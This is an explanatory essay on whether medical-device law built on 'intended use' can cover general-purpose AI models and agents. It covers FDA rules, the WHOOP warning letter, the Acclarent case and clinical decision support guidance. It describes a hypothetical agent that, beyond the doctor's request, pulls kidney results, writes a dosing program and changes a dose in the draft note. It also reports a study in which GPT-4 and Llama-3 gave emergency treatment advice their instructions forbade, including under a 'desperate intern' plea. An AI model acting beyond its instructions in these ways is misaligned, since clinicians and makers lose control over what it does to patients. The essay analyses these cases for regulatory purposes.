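# Regulating AI agents by intended use when their capabilities exceed their stated purpose

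## What is intended use, and why do device regulators start from it?

Intended use is what a product's maker means people to use it for, which regulators judge from objective evidence such as the label, instructions and advertising. EU and British law use the term "intended purpose", which means much the same thing. Medical device regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom start from intended use because it determines whether a product comes under device law, how strict the rules are and what the maker has to prove.

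In the United States, a medical device is roughly any product its maker intends for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. British law has a similar list that also includes monitoring and predicting disease, according to *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a report from the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Neither list depends on what the product can do.

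A flat wooden stick is a medical device when a supplier sells it to clinics for holding down a patient's tongue during a throat examination, but not when a craft shop sells the identical stick for gluing models together. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), a guide for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, uses the tongue depressor as its example of a low-risk device.

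Intended use also determines whether software is a medical device. Software as a medical device (SaMD) is software with a medical purpose that is not part of a hardware device, such as a program that measures tumours on scans. Sandalow and colleagues write that a program that only transcribes a doctor's notes would probably fall outside the authority of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but if the same program also suggests treatments, the FDA could regulate that function as a device.

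A maker applying to the FDA states the device's intended use, which is its general function, and its indications for use, which are the condition, patients and circumstances that the label covers. For the tumour program, the intended use might be measuring tumours on scans, and the indications might be adults with suspected lung cancer, with a radiologist checking each measurement. Off-label use means using an authorised product for a purpose, patient group or setting that its label does not cover. A hospital that ran this program on children's scans would be using it off-label.

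### From purpose to obligations

Several decisions depend on the purpose a maker states for a product. The first, called qualification, is whether the product is a medical device at all. In 2016, the US Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, describing each by its purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists them as software for running a health care facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data, along with some software that advises clinicians and lets them check the basis of the advice.

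Applying such descriptions can be awkward. At the MHRA workshop, held in February 2026, participants considered an app that recommends walking 10,000 steps a day. Most people would call that lifestyle advice. The participants felt that the same sentence, given to patients taking obesity medication, could count as medical advice. (The workshop report records their opinions and is not agency policy.)

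A product that qualifies is then classified by risk. The US has Class I for low risk, Class II for moderate and Class III for high, while the UK and EU have four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. The class also depends on the product's intended purpose. TORTUS, a British company whose product listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes, has declared it a Class I device. According to the MHRA report, the product would probably be reclassified if it went from documenting doctors' decisions to helping make them.

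The class largely decides how much evidence the maker needs and which route the product takes to market. In the US there are three main routes:

- 510(k) clearance requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully marketed, called the predicate.
- De Novo classification is for a new kind of device with low to moderate risk and no predicate.
- Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for high-risk devices and calls for solid clinical evidence.

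In the EU, the maker carries out a conformity assessment to show that the device meets the legal requirements. For all but the lowest-risk products, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the assessment. The UK has its own version, in which approved bodies do the checking.

At this stage, the FDA compares a 510(k) device with its predicate on intended use as well as on technology and performance. More generally, reviewers assess whether a device is safe and effective for its stated use. The maker must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use it did not intend but could have predicted. It does not, however, have to show that the product works for a purpose it never put forward.

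Even for stated purposes, the public evidence is often thin. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device the FDA had authorised up to December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. The search would miss tests that companies ran but kept private, so the other devices may have been tested. Still, if so few makers have shown publicly that patients benefit from the use on the label, there is little reason to expect evidence about other uses.

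Users learn a device's stated purpose from its label. According to Sandalow and colleagues, the FDA also wants labels for AI devices to cover, among other things, the model's input data, outputs, performance and possible sources of bias.

Intended use also matters when a maker changes an authorised device. A substantial change generally requires a new 510(k) submission to the FDA or a supplement to the device's approval. Because AI developers expect to update their products often, Congress in 2022 authorised the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of future changes, with tests for each, that the FDA authorises in advance. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission. But the FDA has indicated that every change under a PCCP must stay within the device's intended use and indications. In Britain, the MHRA report similarly lists broader diagnostic claims, more influence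 on clinical decisions and greater autonomy as changes that may amount to a new intended purpose, and so may lead to reclassification and a fresh conformity assessment.

Finally, device makers have duties after sale, which include reporting adverse events. Postmarket monitoring means checking a product's safety and performance once it is in use. None of the British surveillance duties apply to a product that never qualified as a device, though its maker may add device functions later.

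In the US, the performance of AI devices after sale is getting more attention. In December 2026 ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that works on patient safety, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. Hospitals that join will supply 12 months of operating data, and ECRI will test some devices in its own laboratory and publish results on a public dashboard, according to the Taiwanese journalist 康 (2026), in *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said this was needed because a device that did well in testing before sale may behave quite differently with other patients and routines. His concern is how well a device does its job, but performance figures alone may not reveal whether hospitals are using it for a different one.

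### Why this suited fixed products

For most of the history of device regulation, nearly every device on the market, from tongue depressors to software, kept the same purpose it had on the day of sale. The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's scheme as evaluating a device at a point in time and expecting it to stay largely as it was.

Capability was also narrow. A program that finds tumours on X-rays does not find fractures. To add that ability, engineers have to collect new images, retrain the software and ship a new version. Because the maker had to act deliberately, a change of purpose tended to be easy to notice, and regulators could attach a requirement to that act. The MHRA report similarly notes that a traditional device's purpose held steady unless the manufacturer made a planned, discrete update.

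Starting from purpose also spared regulators from having to regulate everything with a potential medical use. That would cover most of the economy, including laptops, kitchen scales and cotton.

A drawback of regulating by intended use was that makers got some say in whether the rules applied to them. Sandalow and colleagues report that some developers avoid explicit medical claims, or present their products as wellness tools, to stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction, and that consumers may not realise the agency has not reviewed these products. When products were narrow, the harm was limited because a program that made no medical claim usually had little medical ability.

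General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and were not built for any one of them, remove that limit. The FDA and much of the industry call them "foundation models", which the trade news site MedTech Dive describes as large-scale models with numerous possible purposes. According to HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026), conventional software has fairly predictable inputs and outputs, while a generative system accepts open-ended requests, performs several tasks, and may answer similar questions differently. A company can build a product on a general-purpose model for one narrow purpose, but the product keeps the model's other abilities unless the company manages to block them.

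An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps toward a goal, using tools such as software, databases or code it writes. The FDA has begun to consider agents separately. In August 2026 it asked the public whether autonomous multi-step action, the use of external tools and fewer opportunities for human review call for extra evaluation or oversight, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports. So far, the agency thinks some agents may be devices and others not, depending on what they do, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

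### Three ways capability can exceed purpose

Capability here means what a system can do, whether or not anyone intends it to. It can exceed the stated purpose in three ways, which are easy to confuse. For example, a maker might build a note-taking assistant on a general-purpose model and state one purpose for it, turning a recorded consultation into a clinical note.

The model underneath the assistant can also interpret a blood test or propose a diagnosis, but nobody asks it to. Under rules based on intended use, this ability alone normally doesn't change how the assistant is regulated. Similarly, a craft stick could hold down a tongue, but that doesn't make the craft shop a medical device supplier.

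A user may choose to use an AI assistant for something beyond its stated purpose. For example, a doctor who uses one to write notes might ask it what a patient probably has, and it answers. If the assistant is an authorised device, this is off-label use, which regulators have dealt with for decades, but if it is an ordinary chatbot that never qualified as a device, there is no device label to depart from. Participants at the MHRA workshop discussed both situations as off-label use, although a regulator has much more power over the maker when the assistant is an authorised device.

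**Self-expansion** occurs when an agent widens its own range of tasks, by building tools, acquiring skills or taking on new goals, without a decision by its maker. Suppose the doctor asks the assistant, now working as an agent, to finish the note. The agent finds that a kidney test is missing, looks it up in the hospital's records, writes a short program to calculate a safe dose from the result, and puts a changed dose in the draft. Change control covers the maker's changes and the label warns users against certain choices, but here the maker shipped no update and the doctor did not ask for advice on dosing. If the agent keeps its program for the next patient, the product now has a function it lacked when it went on sale.

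The main question is how far regulators can still rely on intended use once products exceed it in these ways. Self-expansion is the hardest case because the chain of obligations is based on the assumption that a person, at the company or at the bedside, decides what the product is for.

The number of AI products regulated this way is growing quickly. The FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices had reached 1,614 by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). The list has 6 entries for 2015 and 335 for 2025. Of the total, 1,553 came through 510(k) clearance, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The true number may be higher, since the FDA has said the list is not meant to be exhaustive.

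Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614 devices, so most are probably still narrow tools that the purpose-based method handles well. It is harder to tell how many contain a general-purpose model. On its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* page, the FDA has encouraged companies to include appropriate information in their public summaries so that a future update can identify devices with functions based on large language models, the general-purpose models that work with text.

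The FDA has not settled how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. When it published its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, in August 2026, it acknowledged that these devices may bring risks that traditional software and earlier AI devices do not. On the paper's web page, it said it was not addressing whether the approaches under discussion fit its existing legal powers or would need new ones.

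## How does US law decide what a product is intended for?

US law decides what a product is for by its maker's objective intent, meaning what a reasonable person would conclude the maker intended from its words and conduct. The maker's private wishes do not settle the matter, and a disclaimer may not either. The rule is 21 CFR 801.4, which the FDA last rewrote in 2021. Under it, a product's design can count as evidence of intent. It is unsettled whether a product's abilities alone could prove intent. This matters a great deal for general-purpose models, which have many abilities that their makers never advertise.

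### The rule, clause by clause

eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a federal regulation, defines intended use by the intent of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling, usually the manufacturer, and their representatives. This intent is "objective" in that regulators and courts infer it from evidence. In *United States v. Carlson*, for example, a Minnesota shop sold synthetic drugs as incense or bath salts labelled "not for human consumption". The judge told jurors to ask what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant information, and they convicted the defendants, according to the FDA's notice of the final rule in the Federal Register (2021).

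Evidence of intended use can come from the maker's expressions, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances of its distribution. Expressions include labelling, advertising, and anything else the maker or its representatives say or write. Even a product's name may count, and the FDA gives the example of "CardioCalm", which implies an effect on the heart.

The FDA's examples of design features as evidence of intended use are all physical. A company might sell a stent for use outside the blood vessels but give it a coating known to change how blood vessels calcify. Another might sell an ultrasonic "massager", although ultrasonic waves do not massage tissue. The FDA treats such features as relevant but not necessarily decisive.

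Circumstances of distribution include who buys the product and where. In *United States v. Travia* (2001), the sellers offered balloons of laughing gas in the parking lot at a rock concert. The court reasoned that the sellers needed no label because buyers knew from the setting what the balloons were for. In a 1992 case, a manufacturer of surgeons' gloves denied that it intended them for medical procedures. But its only customer, the US government, bought them solely for that purpose, and the court held that they were medical devices.

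Intent may also be shown by circumstances in which people use a product, with the maker's knowledge, for a purpose the maker neither labels nor advertises it for. But a firm's knowledge that health care providers are using an authorised device in a new way is not enough by itself to show that the firm intends that use. If the maker of a tumour-measuring program learns that a hospital is running it on children's scans, that knowledge alone does not give the program a new intended use.

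The proviso has three limits. The word "solely" means the FDA can still combine a maker's knowledge with other evidence. The proviso mentions health care providers but not patients. It also protects only products that companies can already lawfully sell for at least one medical use, as the Federal Register notice confirms. The maker of a cleared scanner therefore has a protection that the maker of an ordinary chatbot lacks.

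Finally, a product's intended uses may change after it goes on sale. The rule's example is a distributor or seller who intends different uses from those of its supplier, and who must then provide labelling for the new uses. This would apply to a company that bought access to a general-purpose model and resold it for diagnosing skin cancer. The rule gives no example of a product whose functions change without anyone deciding that they should, as happens in self-expansion.

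All this applies to products already on the market. When the FDA reviews a new device for 510(k) clearance, it determines the intended use solely from the proposed labelling, according to *United States of America v. William Facteau*, a federal appeals court opinion by Lipez (2023). So a reviewer who notices that the device could do something else can't demand clearance for that use too. The agency can at most require cautionary statements on the label, the device lawyer Shapiro (2021) writes in *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*.

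### How the FDA arrived at the 2021 text

The FDA first wrote the rule in 1952. Until 2021 it included a "knowledge provision", which required a manufacturer that knew people would use its device for other purposes to provide adequate labelling for those purposes. Doctors may lawfully use devices off-label, so a company could apparently violate the rule just by knowing that its customers were doing so.

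In 2015, the FDA proposed deleting the provision. In January 2017 it issued a final rule that instead required new labelling whenever the "totality of the evidence" showed that a manufacturer intended an unapproved use. Shapiro calls the final rule shocking and says it arguably strengthened the old provision. Industry groups petitioned the agency the next month, arguing that it had not given fair notice and that the standard was new and had no legal support. The FDA repeatedly postponed the rule, then suspended it indefinitely in March 2018.

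The FDA issued a new proposal in September 2020, which drew about 15 comments. It published the final rule on 2 August 2021, and the rule took effect on 1 September. The final rule dropped the knowledge provision and included the proviso. However, Skadden's *FDA's Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) notes that the agency declined to rule out any type of evidence it had traditionally used.

Industry's main complaint was that the FDA looked beyond promotional claims, and some commenters wanted it to consider nothing else. The agency replied that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed", and that a claims-only rule would let sellers escape regulation by making no claims. It cited the case of a man who imported the active ingredient of some cough medicines and sold it for recreational use. Five of his customers died in four months. The ingredient was not a controlled substance, so prosecutors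 relied on the FDA's authority over drugs.

Commenters also argued that using a company's truthful statements against it violated the First Amendment, and that the rule was too vague to satisfy the Fifth. The FDA answered that courts routinely use speech as evidence of intent. According to Ropes & Gray's *A Question of Intent* (2021), the agency also had a credibility problem because it and the Department of Justice had at times contradicted each other about what evidence counts.

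The objections to the phrase "design or composition" matter most for AI. Some commenters feared that it would discourage companies from making products with several possible uses. The FDA disagreed and gave the example of software containing a medical function that the maker has locked. Reviewers may not examine that function because it is not part of the submission, but the maker must get any required authorisation before unlocking it. Another commenter asked the FDA not to assert a new intended use based solely on design. The agency did not promise this and replied only that it considers all relevant evidence. Elsewhere in the notice, it said that a single piece of evidence may sometimes settle the question.

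### The WHOOP dispute

The new wording soon mattered in a dispute over a fitness band. WHOOP, a Boston company, introduced a feature called Blood Pressure Insights in 2025. The user calibrates it once with an ordinary cuff. The band then estimates the user's systolic and diastolic pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep, according to SGB Media. WHOOP had no FDA authorisation for the feature.

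The FDA met with the company twice that May. In a letter of 2 June, WHOOP argued that it did not intend the feature for diagnosing or treating disease, and that the feature fell under the 2016 exclusion for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle. The FDA rejected these arguments in a warning letter of 14 July, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025).

WHOOP clearly intended customers to use its feature to estimate their blood pressure. The FDA argued that the feature was therefore intended for diagnosis, because measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Other evidence supported this conclusion. WHOOP's website promised "medical-grade health & performance insights", and the app showed readings on a green, yellow and orange gauge that marked a target range. The FDA had also cleared blood pressure monitors whose labels never mentioned hypertension, and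 it saw no reason to treat a similar product differently.

WHOOP's disclaimers did not persuade the FDA, partly because some customers were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. The agency also thought the feature was too risky to count as a wellness product. A falsely low reading could reassure someone who needed treatment, and untreated high blood pressure can lead to strokes and heart attacks. The FDA warned WHOOP that it might seek seizure, an injunction or fines.

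The FDA published the letter the next day, and a day later WHOOP issued a press release defending the feature, according to Mondaq's *What to Watch*. The company compared the feature with other unregulated wellness measurements, such as breathing rate. Bloomberg's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reports that WHOOP said on 14 August it would not disable the feature.

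Several specialists thought the FDA's argument would cover too many products. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, noted that the agency already has a category for pulse oximeters sold for wellness, while the same oximeter sold to a hospital needs 510(k) clearance. Blood oxygen is surely as closely linked to disease as blood pressure. The consultant Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, added that by the FDA's reasoning a bathroom scale would be a medical device, since doctors use weight to diagnose obesity.

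I find these examples hard to answer.

But WHOOP had weakened its own position, as Karow also argues. It used the phrase "medical-grade", and it sold the feature only in its most expensive subscription, alongside functions that the FDA had cleared as medical devices.

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its policy on wellness products with FDA's *General Wellness* (2026). A product with a non-invasive sensor may now report blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose without FDA review if the company intends the readings solely for wellness and meets several conditions:

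- The product does not pierce the skin, is not an implant, and poses no risk that calls for specific regulatory controls.
- The company does not intend it for diagnosing or treating disease, or as a substitute for an authorised device.
- Its claims, functions and outputs do not prompt or guide specific clinical action.
- The company has validated any values that mimic those used clinically.

One example in the guidance is a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure. Such a product may show numbers, ranges and trends, but it falls outside the policy if its labelling, advertising, interface or functions refer to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, recommend treatment, or claim medical-grade accuracy.

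A wellness product may also suggest seeing a doctor, as long as it does not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. At a town hall on the guidance, an FDA official gave the example of a resting heart rate of 100 beats a minute, a clinical threshold for tachycardia. The official said a band may alert the user at that threshold, but the alert should not give the number, name the condition, or use colours or sounds that mark the reading as abnormal. Two bands could therefore detect the same thing, and only the one that named tachycardia would fall outside the policy.

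This was a considerable change. According to Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026), the FDA had previously held that a product had a medical intended use if it had the same features and outputs as a regulated device, whatever its maker claimed.

The FDA closed the WHOOP case on 17 June 2026 with a letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026). The agency said it did not intend to enforce device requirements against the feature, citing the new guidance and changes WHOOP had made to the product and its labelling. The letter covers only the modified feature and does not list the changes. A WHOOP spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the changes included moving the boundaries on the dial so that users would not think it was classifying their blood pressure clinically. WHOOP had already dropped the "medical-grade" wording by January.

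The FDA's guidance is a non-binding policy of not examining whether low-risk wellness products are devices, and a later administration could change it. The FDA never conceded that blood pressure readings fall outside the legal definition of a device, and no court ruled on the "inherently associated" argument.

### Can capability alone prove intent?

The case for treating capability as proof of intended use starts with the words "design or composition". Makers choose how to design their products, so a design can be evidence of a purpose they concealed on the label. The FDA argues that claims matter most for something like honey, which has no therapeutic effect and becomes a drug only when a seller calls it a cure. When a product does affect the body, the seller can't automatically avoid the agency's jurisdiction by not mentioning the effect.

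*United States v. Facteau*, for example, concerned Acclarent, a device company that obtained clearance in 2006 for a small balloon to keep a sinus open after surgery and moisten it with saline. But its engineers had sized the balloon's pores so that Kenalog, a steroid much thicker than saline, would seep out slowly, and saline ran straight out. The project specification called for delivering Kenalog for 14 days, and the chief executive, William Facteau, had signed a document making steroid delivery a "key requirement", according to Ropes & Gray's *District Court Upholds Acclarent Executives' Strict Liability Conviction for Off-Label Promotion* (2020).

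A jury convicted Facteau and Acclarent's head of sales of distributing an adulterated and misbranded device, and the appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2023. The balloon's design was powerful evidence because it worked poorly for the stated use but well for the unstated one. Prosecutors could also point to a conference Acclarent had sponsored, where surgeons demonstrated the balloon with Kenalog, and to a company presentation that described the balloon as a way to deliver drugs.

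Other courts have given weight to what a product does. In 1994, an appeals court found that Pets Smellfree, a food additive for reducing pet odour, was a drug. The court relied heavily on expert testimony that an antibiotic in the additive reduced bacteria in the animals' mouths and digestive systems. But the seller was also openly promoting the result the antibiotic produced.

The opposing argument is that a company can foresee a use without intending it, as a kitchen knife maker can foresee stabbings. The leading decision is *Action on Smoking and Health v. Harris* (Tamm, 1980). Campaigners had asked the FDA to regulate cigarettes as drugs because people smoke them for nicotine's effects on the body. The agency refused because cigarette companies made no health claims, and the court upheld the refusal. Judge Tamm wrote that consumers' behaviour can show what sellers intend, but only if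 consumers use the product "predominantly and in fact nearly exclusively" for that purpose.

The court worried that a looser test would cover too many products. Tamm cited a government lawyer who had told the Senate that pistols and bullets are presumably intended to affect the body, yet nobody thinks they are drugs. He also cited an earlier ruling on high-dose vitamins, in which Judge Henry Friendly wrote that even if the vitamins were useless as food for most people, that would not prove they had a therapeutic purpose.

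Tamm's decision deferred to the FDA, which did not want jurisdiction, so the court did not have to decide whether the agency could have claimed it. The FDA tried to claim it in 1996. The Department of Justice defended the new policy in court, offering foreseeability, consumer use and manufacturers' intent as separate grounds for finding that the companies intended nicotine's effects. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the FDA authority over tobacco, but the majority declined to decide what counts as intended use. The four dissenting justices agreed with the FDA that intent does not require a claim.

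None of these decisions establishes that capability alone is enough to prove intended use. They are reasonably consistent if capability counts as evidence to the extent that it reflects a choice by the manufacturer. Acclarent chose the size of its device's pores, and only use with the steroid explains that choice. Cigarette companies also design their products carefully, but the campaigners in the 1980 case had offered evidence only about smokers.

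Shapiro argues that the FDA can't clear a device and later use its design as evidence that the maker intended a different use, because that would evade the law that limits reviewers to the proposed labelling. Acclarent's case involved more than the device's design, since the company also marketed the unapproved use.

### A model that can diagnose but is sold as an assistant

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model as an assistant for writing, coding and research. It makes no medical claims and tells users to consult a doctor. A user describes a rash and a fever, and the assistant names the most likely disease. (A dedicated health product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, would be a different case.)

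The assistant's design is weak evidence of a medical purpose. The training that lets it recognise measles also lets it explain tax law, so its ability to diagnose doesn't point to a specific design choice the way Acclarent's pores did. The evidence would be much stronger if the company had trained the model on diagnostic cases or listed accurate diagnosis as a requirement in an internal specification.

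Safety work can make a company's intent harder to infer. A company that expects medical questions may hire doctors to test the answers and reduce dangerous mistakes, and its records could look much like those of a company building a diagnostic tool. The FDA has said that when a firm sends health care providers safety warnings about an unapproved use, it would not treat those warnings as evidence of intent. The same reasoning could apply to safety testing, but the agency's example concerned warnings about drugs.

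The company's knowledge is more of a problem, because it almost certainly knows that people ask its assistant for diagnoses. The proviso in 801.4 does not stop the FDA from using this knowledge as evidence, because the assistant is not an authorised device and many of the people asking are patients. But the knowledge would probably be insufficient under Tamm's test, since people use a general assistant for many things besides medicine. Selling the assistant mainly to emergency departments would change that, much as having a single medical customer did for the glove manufacturer.

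The FDA's "inherently associated" argument against WHOOP does not help establish whether the company behind the assistant intended it for diagnosis. WHOOP built and advertised a feature for estimating blood pressure, and the dispute was over whether that purpose was medical. Naming a disease is more closely associated with diagnosis than a blood pressure reading is, and diagnosis is obviously a medical purpose. The dispute about the assistant would be over whether the company had that purpose at all.

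The 2026 guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026). An AI assistant that names diseases would have trouble qualifying as a wellness product, but failing to qualify does not make it a medical device. The FDA would still have to show that the company intended a medical use.

Under current decisions, the FDA would probably lose if its only evidence were the model's ability and the company's knowledge of how people use it. It would have a much better case if it could show that the company had deliberately developed the ability, advertised it, or sold it to people who wanted it for medical work. If an agent wrote its own dosing calculator, design evidence against its maker would be weaker still, because nobody at the company designed the calculator. The FDA would have to look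 instead at what the company knew about the calculator and whether the company left it in place after finding out.

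## When does a general-purpose AI model become a medical device?

A general-purpose model becomes part of a medical device when a company builds it into a product with a medical purpose. The FDA regulates the finished product, or the medical functions in it, and generally does not regulate the underlying model. This approach works well enough when a company markets a product as a diagnostic tool, but it is much harder to apply to a chatbot that people consult about their symptoms even though its maker says it is not for diagnosis.

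### The product and the model underneath

The FDA explained its position in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for its Digital Health Advisory Committee. Developers of foundation models usually don't intend them as medical devices, but a company that adapts one for a product with a medical purpose may have to meet FDA requirements for that product. For example, if the same model underlies a program that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report, the FDA would consider the purpose of each product.

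According to Covington, the agency's August 2026 discussion paper keeps this approach, under which the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device. That makes the manufacturer responsible for a model it may know little about. The 2024 paper warns that it may struggle to find out how a developer trained the model, and that changes to the model's data could affect the device's intended use.

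A single product can also contain several functions with different legal statuses, which the FDA sorts into three groups. Some are not devices, such as teaching tools for clinicians. Others, such as some health reminders for people with chronic diseases, may be devices but pose a low risk, so the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules. It calls this policy enforcement discretion. The FDA actively regulates the rest, including software that analyses a patient's details and recommends a specific diagnosis or treatment to that patient.

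Functions are easy to tell apart when each has its own button, but a chatbot provides all of them through one text box. The 2024 paper describes a hypothetical app that looks up whether a herb interacts with a drug. The FDA generally wouldn't enforce device rules against a conventional version. A version running on a generative model might also suggest a different herb or drug, which would be a new device function. Similarly, a program for summarising a medical visit might add a diagnosis that nobody had mentioned.

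The FDA says that such behaviour can make the bounds of a product's intended use hard to confirm. This is a slightly odd way to put it, since an invented diagnosis is a malfunction and says little about what the maker meant the program to do. But the paper also says that a poorly controlled product may behave in ways that would bring it under FDA oversight, which comes close to letting a product's behaviour decide its status. (The paper was written for discussion and did not change policy.)

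### The exclusion for decision support

Clinical decision support software helps people make medical decisions, for example by suggesting diagnoses or treatments. In 2016 Congress excluded some of it from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four criteria that a software function must meet:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
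2. Its maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. Its maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

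All four criteria depend on intent. Offering a chatbot to radiologists to read X-rays would violate the first criterion, but the chatbot's ability to read them would not by itself.

The FDA reads the criteria quite strictly. A phone photo counts as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, so a function for assessing pictures of moles would fail the first criterion. Software that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor remains a device because the stream is a pattern, whereas a single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information.

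The fourth criterion may be the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the software and what data they relied on. One example in the guidance is a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It is a device because the doctor can't tell which inputs it used, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables led to the recommendation.

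A company using someone else's general-purpose model may be unable to supply those details either. It could have the model cite a clinical guideline for every recommendation so that a doctor could check the advice, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy the FDA. The guidance mentions AI only in passing, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance does not explain how AI products could meet the criteria or how the agency will regulate chatbots for clinicians.

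The FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. The most important change is to the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 version treated such software as a device, so developers seemed to have to offer several options even when only one made sense. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington points out that the agency did not change its reading of the law or define "clinically appropriate".

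The guidance pairs examples that qualify for this leniency with small changes that would disqualify them. In each case below, a health care professional receives the output.

| The FDA would not enforce device rules | The FDA would regulate it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
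| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

### Why patients and emergencies are treated differently

The exclusion relies on a professional who can catch the software's mistakes, but in an emergency the professional may not have time. The FDA cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which gets worse when people have to act quickly. They may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the software did not prompt them. Software that analyses a patient's records and alerts a doctor to possible sepsis is therefore a device. The 2022 guidance covered the problem of urgency under the third criterion, and the new version covers it under the fourth, with much the same result.

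Patients may have time to review the advice but lack the training to judge it. The third criterion covers only recommendations to health care professionals, and under the guidance, software that makes them to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The FDA still declines to enforce the rules against some low-risk products, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a daily coping technique. But the January revision added no leniency for health chatbots or symptom checkers. According to Covington, drafts that preceded the 2022 guidance proposed some leniency for consumer tools, but the FDA left it out of the final version.

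Suppose a program suggests that a rash could be shingles and that an antiviral might help. It may fall within the exclusion if it shows this to a doctor along with its reasons, but showing the same words to the patient is a device function. A general chatbot often can't determine whether its user is a doctor or a patient. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA's discussion paper also raises the possibility that a chatbot will start with general information and become more directive during the conversation.

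### Testing whether instructions are enough

A developer might try to stay within the exclusion by telling the model what it may not do. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested this approach on versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 from May and October 2024.

They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it, so it could only support a health care professional, not replace or direct their judgment. They also warned it against giving a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency. A second version of the instructions added 48 examples of device and non-device functions, copied from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

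The researchers then asked for advice on preventive care, followed by advice on one of five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, acute stroke or opioid overdose. They ran each scenario five times. Finally, they tried a "desperate intern" request, in which the user pleaded for help and claimed not to know what to do.

Both models stayed within the rules on preventive care, although Llama-3 sometimes began a device-like answer and then replaced it with an apology. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice every time and Llama-3 did so 52% of the time. Adding the 48 examples did not change either overall rate. The intern's plea had mixed effects:

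| Device-like answers | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, basic instructions | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency, with 48 examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, basic instructions | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, with 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

Each percentage appears to come from only 25 answers, so the differences between the smaller figures may not mean much. The models are more than two years old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. GPT-4's result in emergencies is still striking, because the instructions had warned against exactly what it did.

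Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their table of selected recommendations, in which Llama-3's recommendations include aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, although aspirin treats neither.

The experiment showed that a prompt did not reliably keep the two models within a stated purpose. It did not show that GPT-4 was legally a device, because the researchers compared its answers with criteria about what a maker intends, and they acknowledge that decision support was not a specified use of either model. The 2026 guidance probably would not change the scoring much, since its more lenient treatment of single recommendations does not cover emergencies.

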